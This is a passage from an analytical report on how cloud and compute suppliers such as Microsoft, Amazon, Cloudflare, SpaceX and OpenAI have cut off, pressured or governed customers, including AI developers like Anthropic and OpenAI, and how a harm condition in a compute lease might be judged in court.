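Microsoft took longer to decide than any other supplier discussed here. In May 2025, after months of complaints from staff and the public, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had "found no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm for the review.

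On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, up to "a million calls an hour". Microsoft opened a second review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

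Microsoft barred customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its evidence about Israel's defense ministry was mostly usage records. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reports that Microsoft found records of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments" (Windows Central, *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*).

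The two reviews reached different results but did not contradict each other. In May the company looked for evidence of harm to people in Gaza and found none. In August the Guardian identified the customer, country and kind of data to look at, which made the company's own billing records informative. SpaceX would be in much the same position with Claude. Its records of chips and power could support someone else's detailed accusation, but they are unlikely to prompt one.

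Microsoft's decision covered only particular subscriptions, which it discussed with the ministry, and left its other work for Israel alone. The decision also came late. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the country within days of the Guardian's first story, and sources in Israeli intelligence said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon didn't comment. Nothing suggests that the surveillance ended when Microsoft stopped contributing to it.

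Smith justified the decision by telling staff that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" but a company, and that companies decide what to offer their customers. Prince had written almost the same sentence about Cloudflare in 2019 but concluded that a company lacks the political legitimacy to judge what its customers publish. Both can be correct about the same decision, because Smith was claiming a legal right and Prince was denying that he had legitimate authority.

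### A customer that bargained the say away

Israel had already protected much of its government computing against a decision like Microsoft's. In 2021 it signed Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion for cloud services from Google and Amazon. The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported in October 2025 that the contract bars both companies from suspending Israel's access or restricting its use of the services, even if Israel breaks their ordinary terms. The companies reportedly face financial penalties if they do. The full contract isn't public, and both companies have denied that it lets them evade their legal obligations.

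In the Nimbus contract, Amazon reportedly promised a government that it would never cut off its service, as it did to WikiLeaks in a day and to Parler over a weekend. That promise might prevent Amazon from deciding to stop hosting the recordings from the Netherlands, but nobody has confirmed that they were moved to Amazon or that Nimbus would cover them.

Israel could get these terms because it was a large customer that several cloud companies wanted, and because it considered the risk of suspension before it signed. Anthropic was also a large customer, but it was short of compute when it made its deal with SpaceX. A developer in a stronger position could ask for a Nimbus clause, but its supplier would then be unable to stop helping with a serious wrong and would lose most of the leverage that the United Nations expects companies to use.

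### When the customer's new owner is a rival

Model developers are also suppliers, and two have cut off makers of programming tools because of who was buying those companies. In spring 2025 OpenAI was reportedly about to acquire Windsurf, whose tool let programmers use Claude. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

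Nobody accused Windsurf of doing anything wrong. Its users could still reach Claude by paying Anthropic directly and connecting their own accounts. The planned sale to OpenAI fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access. So Anthropic has used its position as a supplier in the way it might fear from SpaceX, and gave far less warning than the 90 days in its lease.

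In August 2026 OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, a competing tool that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion in shares. OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

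The reason OpenAI gave was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. As an example, it accused X of breaching an agreement with OpenAI after Musk bought the platform. Shah and Kalia reported that OpenAI's contract with Cursor also gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. If OpenAI had waited for Cursor to misbehave, it might have lost that right.

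OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason, since it sells its own programming tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive weapon. IDC also notes that programmers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts. This exception makes some sense if OpenAI mainly feared misuse by SpaceX, because those users have their own contracts with OpenAI. It makes equal sense if OpenAI wanted to keep the customers without selling through Cursor.

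OpenAI judged Cursor by its new owner's record and cited no breach by Cursor itself. Anthropic at least acknowledged the rivalry openly.

### What set suppliers off, and what it achieved

| Case | Who or what pressed | Rule or reason given | Notice | Outside review | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | A senator's staff | Rights in the documents, danger to people | None reported | None | Moved to Europe and kept publishing |
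| Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer, 2017 | Public anger, hackers | "Sole discretion" | None reported | None | Back online quickly |
| Cloudflare and 8chan, 2019 | A mass shooting | "Lawless by design" | Hours | None | Returned under a new name |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Reports of violent posts, the Capitol riot | Acceptable-use policy | About a day | A court, after the cut-off | Back in February; users had gone to similar sites |
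| Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, 2022 | An online campaign | Threat to life | None, according to the site's side | None, though police had been told | Back online with half the activity |
| SpaceX and Ukraine (Crimea), 2022 | Ukraine, which wanted more service | Complicity in war | Not applicable, as SpaceX refused new service | None | Attack failed; a later one went ahead |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists and staff | No mass surveillance of civilians | Seven weeks after the first story | None with power to overrule | Recordings reportedly moved beforehand |
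| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Reported sale to OpenAI | Choice of partners, scarce compute | Under five days | None | Access restored after a different sale |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Sale to SpaceX | Distrust of the new owner | 76 days | None | Users may connect their own accounts |

In all six cases where a supplier withdrew service over harm, it did so after a scandal, a campaign or a question from someone powerful. The Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms had been vile for years before Cloudflare dropped them. If compute owners behave the same way, they will probably leave a harm condition unused until Claude makes headlines for something dreadful, then invoke it within days. Publicity is a poor guide to how serious a harm is, since a model that helped a competent poisoner might cause no scandal.

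The suppliers weren't very consistent either. Cloudflare gave a different reason each time and reversed a published policy in three days. Amazon enforced its terms against a small publisher and reportedly waived them for a government. Microsoft handled its case best, because it named a rule, looked for evidence and withdrew only the services involved. But even its customer had nobody independent to appeal to. Parler was the only customer to get a hearing before a judge, and by then its site had been down for days.

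The cut-offs usually ended the supplier's own part in the conduct but did much less to reduce the conduct itself. Kiwi Farms shrank by half only after many companies acted within weeks of each other. Horta Ribeiro and his colleagues suggest acting against several fringe networks at once for the same reason. A single compute owner that reclaims its machines shouldn't expect to do better than Amazon did with Parler, unless the developer can't get compute elsewhere.

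These nine cases can't establish how suppliers normally behave, because they became famous for being controversial. Hosting companies drop spammers and fraudsters all the time, and hardly anybody writes about it. Successful warnings are even harder to see. If a cloud company privately warns 100 customers and 95 fix the problem, the public may hear only about a few of the other five. So the famous cases could make suppliers look more impulsive and less effective than they are.

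These cases also involve customers that were easy to move. The owner of Kiwi Farms had about seven terabytes of data to move, which fits on a few hard drives. No obscure host in another country has enough spare GPUs to replace Colossus 1. A frontier developer might therefore suffer far more from a cut-off than these websites did, and might give in to a threat that Kiwi Farms would have dismissed.

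## What investors that supply compute have been allowed to decide

A compute owner that also holds shares in the developer has gentler ways to influence it than threatening to cut off its compute. The owner may hear about decisions early, or the developer may need its consent, and the developer will hesitate to displease a company whose money it may need again. Microsoft has been in this position with OpenAI since 2019. By late 2024 it had invested over $13 billion, and for years OpenAI could buy compute only from Microsoft.

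Much of what the public knows about Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI comes from the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which read both companies' internal documents. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) omits many passages at the companies' request, but it clearly describes Microsoft's formal rights, which were modest. Microsoft had the usual protections of a financial investor and couldn't appoint a director. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint one to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right.

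### The joint safety board and the test in India

The two companies also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described to the British government before a summit on AI safety. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in products. For each review, their staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The process began in 2021 and covered several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did its own safety review of each product it built on a model.

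This was a sensible way for an investor to share in safety decisions, because both companies knew in advance what would trigger a review and both could examine the evidence. But Microsoft didn't say whether the board could forbid a release or what would happen if its members disagreed. It also didn't mention any outside members, and both companies hoped to make money from the models.

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the board it had recently helped to create. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft reportedly denied the test at first and confirmed it later. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

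The dates are a little uncertain. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, before the joint board's process existed. It acknowledged this in February 2023 and said the feature was based on "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. So the accusation is about when Microsoft added GPT-4 to the chatbot.

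Microsoft also built GPT-4 into Bing for everyone after OpenAI had warned it to go slowly. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned that reducing the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. A New York Times journalist soon had disturbing conversations with the chatbot, which called itself Sydney. In its defence, Microsoft told the British government that it had tested Bing Chat extensively, released it first as a limited preview and capped the length of conversations.

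The safety argument for giving a compute owner a say is that the owner can act as a second check on a careless developer. In both of these disputes, however, the developer wanted to wait and the owner didn't. Microsoft could go ahead because it had a licence to use the model and the machines to run it. A joint review would have restrained Microsoft only if OpenAI could have enforced the result.

### Five days in November 2023

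On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board didn't consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. Microsoft had no formal power to object.

On Sunday evening, Microsoft announced it had hired Altman to run a new AI research lab. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Microsoft confirmed on Tuesday morning that it would hire any of them. That evening, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

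The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Altman, his executives and the staff put pressure on the board themselves, and Microsoft had little direct contact with its members. Altman asked for Microsoft's views on the new board, but those views weren't decisive. The CMA also thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

That support was effective partly because Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff more than salaries. It had the supercomputers they were already using and a licence to OpenAI's technology, which made their threat to leave more credible than an offer from most other employers would have. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, once said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work itself: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything."

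Any company may offer people jobs, and a board that has lost most of its staff is in trouble whatever its investors do. But OpenAI had given a nonprofit's board control so that its mission could come before profit. Microsoft had no vote on that board, yet it helped the staff overturn the board's most important decision. Microsoft then gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and gave up that right in July 2024.

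### When influence becomes control

The CMA opened its inquiry three weeks after Altman's dismissal to find out whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can significantly influence another company's strategy and market behaviour. It has de facto control if it can determine them in practice, and legal control if it owns a controlling interest.

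Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but later told the CMA that Microsoft had potential levers over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used those levers. The published decision doesn't name the inputs.

The CMA concluded that supplying the compute let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. Some of the details are missing, but the pressure affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. The collaboration didn't go ahead, and the company built its own product using OpenAI's publicly available service. Microsoft seems to have been content with a separate deal between OpenAI and Apple.

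In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI chose which models to develop, had found other investors and sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for compute. In January 2025, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply most new capacity, keeping only a right of first refusal, and had let OpenAI build more capacity with other partners. If Microsoft had remained the only supplier, the CMA might well have decided differently.

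Microsoft had acquired its influence over OpenAI too long ago for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review it, so the CMA's decision to drop its probe wasn't an approval of that influence. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reports that Joel Bamford, who made the decision, warned that it wasn't "a clean bill of health" on competition. The article also cites critics who linked the decision to a changed political environment.

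Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French developer, was an easier case than its partnership with OpenAI, which had to rely on Microsoft's compute. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) also found that the deal didn't qualify for review. Microsoft stood to own less than 1 per cent of Mistral, with no board seat and no veto over strategy. Microsoft supplied compute to Mistral too, but Mistral could also use other clouds and wasn't commercially dependent on Microsoft's compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*.

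### Who could declare artificial general intelligence

Under its partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI could end Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology by achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

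Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The board was not neutral, since the declaration would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's claims on its technology. The charter's definition of AGI was also vague enough to argue about for years. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test, under which OpenAI's systems had to be capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A profit figure is easier to check than whether software outperforms most people, but someone would still have had to judge what the systems were capable of earning.

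On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The panel's confirmation would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that access hadn't already expired in 2030. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them.

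Before this agreement, Microsoft was in a position a little like Anthropic's under the reclaim statement. OpenAI could take something valuable away from Microsoft by announcing that a vaguely defined event had occurred, and OpenAI would gain by announcing it. Under the agreement, Microsoft has a stake of roughly 27 per cent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and outside experts must verify any such announcement. Anthropic could cite this arrangement if SpaceX called an independent panel impractical.

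The October agreement also gave OpenAI, the developer, a say over how Microsoft used its own computers. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, the models had to stay within a compute limit. OpenAI described this limit as much larger than the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The panel lost its say over these payments after six months. Under the revision that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. As late as February, the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Nobody has reported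 that the panel ever considered a case.

So the companies replaced a disputed event with fixed dates. This works well for payments and licences, because both sides can accept an arbitrary date. A date can't replace a harm condition, though, because SpaceX can't agree in advance on when Claude will become dangerous.

Microsoft's practical influence shrank over the same period. In October it gave up its right of first refusal on compute, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI then made a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. In April Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI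 Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still offers its products on Microsoft's cloud first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to, but it may now sell them through any other cloud.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on documents that the five companies supplied up to September 2024. The FTC staff don't judge whether anyone broke the law, and they withhold many details, often including which partnership they are discussing.

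FTC staff found that executives of at least one cloud company could consult with or advise the AI developer it partnered with, and that at least one cloud company received advance notice of the developer's important decisions. The cloud companies used such rights to varying degrees, and some rights could affect the developer's daily business more than others. One person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, although Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director.

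Some of the rights concerned the timing and quality of releases. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and it couldn't reserve a substantially better model for its own customers. These rights gave the cloud company influence over when and where people could use a model, but they protected the company's sales and had no stated connection with safety.

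Amazon and Google have gained little formal power at Anthropic from their large investments. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the October 2026 prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi, both receive non-voting Class N shares, which regain their votes only when the holder sells them. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, although the founders and employees together can overrule it.

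The CMA looked at both partnerships in 2024. It concluded that Google hadn't acquired material influence over Anthropic. It closed the Amazon case because the deal fell below the size thresholds for review, so it didn't have to decide how much influence Amazon had.

In practice, Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google, and has committed more than $100 billion to each for cloud services. Anthropic would find it hard to ignore a suggestion from an executive at either company. But nobody has reported Amazon or Google trying to change how Claude behaves, and both kept supplying Anthropic when the Pentagon tried to isolate it. This is weak evidence of restraint, because private advice rarely makes the news. Anthropic's case does show that a developer can take billions of dollars in investment from its suppliers without giving them a vote.

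### The conditions for G42

Microsoft set conditions openly when it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. G42's links with Chinese companies had worried American officials. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies also signed a binding agreement on security and developing AI responsibly, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

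G42 could consider these terms before it accepted the investment, whereas Anthropic got the reclaim statement in a post on X. Microsoft also had a seat on G42's board, so it didn't need to rely on hints. Both governments received assurances, so Microsoft wasn't acting only on its own view of what was safe.

The agreement is weaker as protection for the public. The companies announced its terms only in general language, so outsiders can't check whether G42 is keeping them. American officials were mainly concerned with keeping advanced technology away from China, which is a narrower aim than protecting everyone G42's models might harm. Microsoft also needed Washington's goodwill to expand in the Gulf, so acting responsibly served its business interests. It is still unknown what Microsoft would do if the two conflicted.

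### Whether a stake makes the say more legitimate

A compute supplier that has invested in the developer has more to lose than one that only rents out compute. If Claude caused a scandal that ruined Anthropic, SpaceX would lose a customer, but Amazon would lose both a customer and the value of its shares. An investor may also know more about the developer. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to model specifications, development methods and financial data, and that at least one pair of companies exchanged employees. SpaceX may see little more than electricity use and network traffic. An investor with a place in the developer's governance also has to defend its views to people who know the facts and may disagree.

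These are good reasons to listen to an investor about a developer's strategy, but weaker reasons to let the investor make decisions about harm to other people. An investor can lose only what it put in, while the public can lose much more.

Suppose an investor owns 27 per cent of a developer worth $500 billion, roughly Microsoft's position in October 2025. Releasing a new model has a 99 per cent chance of adding $50 billion to the developer's value and a 1 per cent chance of destroying the developer and doing $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The investor would gain $13.5 billion in the first case and lose $135 billion in the second. Its expected gain is about $12 billion, so it has a financial reason to favour the release. The expected damage to everyone else is $100 billion, twice what all the shareholders together could gain.

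Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A compute owner's loss can be smaller than its investment suggests, because much of the money comes back as payments for cloud services. One company told the FTC's staff, in an internal document, that if its partner ran out of money it could resell the machines or use them itself.

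The evidence from Microsoft and OpenAI mostly supports the sceptics. In the two reported disputes about safety, Microsoft chose to deploy sooner. The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial goals. This is only one relationship, though, and Microsoft may have stopped dangerous uses of OpenAI's models in unreported meetings. The G42 case shows that an investor can ask for safeguards, at least when governments want them too.

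An investor's objection to a release should still count for more than its approval. The investor profits when the model sells, so if it asks the developer to wait, it probably has a serious reason. This is less true of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also build their own models and could gain from delaying a competitor. SpaceX would also be both an investor and a competitor if it bought shares in Anthropic. Owning the shares would give it less reason to invent a harm than it has now, but more reason to overlook a real one.

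A joint safety board could require both Microsoft and OpenAI to approve a release, so that either could block it. Under that rule, Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's agreement before showing GPT-4 to anyone in India. OpenAI would also have needed a way to make Microsoft wait, such as keeping the model on machines that Microsoft didn't run.

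## What a developer, its users and the public can do about a cut-off

A developer can protect itself against a cut-off by having other machines, outside the compute owner's control, where it can run its models. If it has none, it can ask a court to make the owner keep the machines on. The developer's users and the public have fewer options, because they have no contract with the compute owner and mostly learn about the deal from documents that companies write for investors.

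### Few owners to choose from

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate misses some chips and converts the rest into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, using their theoretical top speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also defines ownership loosely, crediting machines to a company even if outside investors own part of the data centre, as with some of the sites SpaceX acquired with xAI.

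Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.19 million H100 equivalents, give or take several hundred thousand, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI and 615,000 for SpaceX's own AI team. The Anthropic figure is based largely on OpenAI's memo to investors about its competitor, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

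If Anthropic lost SpaceX's machines, it would mostly have to seek replacements from companies it already depends on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, Oracle is one of OpenAI's, and Meta has no cloud division. Smaller clouds such as Nscale and Lambda add some choice. The leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. But much of the rest is used to choose adverts and recommend videos, and its owners won't stop that work to replace capacity Anthropic lost in a dispute with Musk.

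### How much Anthropic would lose

Nobody outside the two companies has published what share of Claude's machines belongs to SpaceX. Readers can estimate it roughly from the five largest deals stated in Anthropic's October prospectus. Tom's Hardware lists those deals and their terms.

| Supplier | Commitment | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37.2 billion at the full rate |
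| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years | $32.2 billion |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $15.6 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $6.8 billion |

These averages add up to about $103 billion a year, and SpaceX's share is 36 per cent. But the averages spread each of the other deals evenly over its term, even though much of that capacity doesn't exist yet. Anthropic expects to have all of SpaceX's capacity by December 2026, so SpaceX's share in the coming year could be larger.

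The amended prospectus of 10 November allows a second estimate. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It isn't clear whether that sum includes the months of SpaceX rent that Anthropic could still cancel. The two extremes are:

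- all of SpaceX's rent is included: 37.2 ÷ 70.7 = 53 per cent
- none of it is included: 37.2 ÷ (70.7 + 37.2) = 34 per cent

The true figure should lie between the two, since the months Anthropic can't cancel presumably count. Both calculations are a little high because they assume that SpaceX charges the full rate all year and that Anthropic buys nothing beyond its commitments. But SpaceX's accounts also suggest a large share. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's total compute bill in the second quarter was $5.6 billion.

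SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute spending may overstate its share of the machines, because Anthropic may pay SpaceX more per unit of compute. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or roughly $5.30 per GPU per hour. Epoch AI estimates that it paid about $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of an H100 in 2024. Some of SpaceX's chips do the work of two and a half H100s, so the premium per unit of compute could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 170 per cent. If SpaceX's compute costs twice as much per unit as everyone else's, its share of the machines is between 21 and 36 per cent. A third is a reasonable working figure for that share.

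If Anthropic lost a third of its compute, it could keep serving all its users by cutting back on other work. In the first half of 2026 it spent 27 per cent of its compute bill on paying customers and at most 7 per cent on free users. The other 66 per cent went to training, research and its own use of Claude. If those proportions still hold, Anthropic would have to cut those three uses by half. If it lost half its compute, it would have to cut them by about three quarters.

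This assumes that the work can move between types of chip. Anthropic has built software that distributes jobs across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, UA.News reports, but some jobs probably run better on some chips than on others. Anthropic would also have to put serving its current customers ahead of training its next model. A developer that believes its competitors are about to overtake it might instead limit how much its users can use the model.

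### Ninety days to replace a data centre

Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and new capacity can take well over a year to come online. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had agreed to lease 460 megawatts in West Virginia from Nscale, a London cloud company that planned to begin service there in late 2027. The lease is for somewhat more capacity than Colossus 1 provides, at a site that Microsoft had considered and given up.

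If SpaceX gave notice and Anthropic ordered replacement machines the same day, Anthropic would keep the old ones for three months and then wait another nine to fifteen months for the new ones. Chips already on order from Broadcom and AMD will start arriving in 2027 and could fill part of the gap, but Anthropic presumably planned to use them alongside SpaceX's. Hindustan Times counts around 10 gigawatts of capacity that Anthropic secured over the summer, so the share of its computing capacity that SpaceX could cut off should fall as new sites open.

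A finished data centre without a tenant would greatly shorten the wait, as Colossus 1 did in May. Anthropic can't count on finding another, though it could pay well for one. At the end of September, before its share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines.

In the June letter to the SEC, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers wrote that the capacity Anthropic rents "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce, and that SpaceX could otherwise use it for its own models. That scarcity would also make it hard for Anthropic to find another supplier.

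Anthropic would recover some computing capacity if the new tenant of Colossus moved from another data centre, because the machines that tenant left behind would become available. If SpaceX kept Colossus for Grok, that would not free up any machines elsewhere.

The type of chip also affects how easily an owner can replace a customer. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's processors because fewer customers can use them. An owner of TPUs therefore has more reason to keep Anthropic as a customer than SpaceX does, since almost any developer would take SpaceX's Nvidia chips.

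Anthropic Direct, the plan to lease chips separately from the buildings that house them, should reduce the risk further. Under one deal announced on 26 October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. A company that only leases equipment has no competing model and little reason to care what Claude says about politics, but it is also unlikely to notice if Claude becomes dangerous.

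The plan makes Anthropic more dependent on its financiers. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic may cover some lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom at 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and the notes can be converted into its shares at a 15 per cent discount. Such terms could make it harder for a developer to afford safety measures that reduce its sales.

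### Laws that help customers switch

The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025, it has entitled customers to switch on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help with the move while keeping the service running, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

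The UK had no equivalent law when the CMA finished its inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. The inquiry concluded that technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data discouraged customers from switching. It recommended that the CMA consider Amazon and Microsoft for a legal status that would let the regulator impose special rules on them.

These measures would do little for Anthropic. The Data Act protects customers in the EU, while Anthropic is an American company renting machines in Tennessee. The Act also helps customers leave a provider but doesn't oblige the provider to keep them. Anthropic could easily copy Claude onto another company's disks, but it would still need chips to run it. The seven-month limit is more useful as a guide to drafting leases, because European legislators thought a difficult move could take more than twice as long as SpaceX's notice period.

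### If the lease contains the harm condition

If Anthropic's lease does contain the condition and Anthropic sues after SpaceX invokes it, the outcome would depend largely on wording that nobody outside the two companies has seen.

American judges often consult the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Section 228 covers contracts in which one side's duty depends on that side being satisfied. Courts should prefer to read the condition as met if a reasonable person in that side's position would be satisfied, provided this is practical to determine. Otherwise, that side need only be honest about whether it is satisfied.

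A painter who promises a portrait to the client's satisfaction has to please that client, however odd the client's taste, but a builder usually only has to satisfy a reasonable person. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), a contractor rejected the aluminium walls of a General Motors factory because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight. The contract left the decision to the owner's representative and mentioned artistic effect. A federal appeals court still applied the reasonable-person standard, because it didn't believe the parties had meant to let someone reject a factory wall on aesthetic grounds.

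Harm to humanity falls somewhere between a portrait, where a court asks whether the buyer was honestly dissatisfied, and a factory wall, where it asks whether a reasonable buyer would be. A judge can decide whether a reasonable compute owner would think that Claude had broken into a hospital, but would find it much harder to decide whether such an owner would think that Claude's opinions about men harm humanity. In the second case, the court might ask only whether Musk honestly thought so, which would give him the most freedom on the subjects where people disagree most.

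Musk's post doesn't mention satisfaction. Read literally, it lets SpaceX reclaim the compute if the AI does harm, whatever SpaceX thinks. A contract that copied his sentence would leave a court to decide whether the harm had happened, and SpaceX would have to prove that it had. A lawyer working for SpaceX would want to add "in SpaceX's sole discretion".

| Wording of the condition | Standard a court would probably apply | Would the test breaches of July 2026 be enough? |
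|---|---|---|
| If Claude harms humanity | The court decides on the evidence | Probably not |
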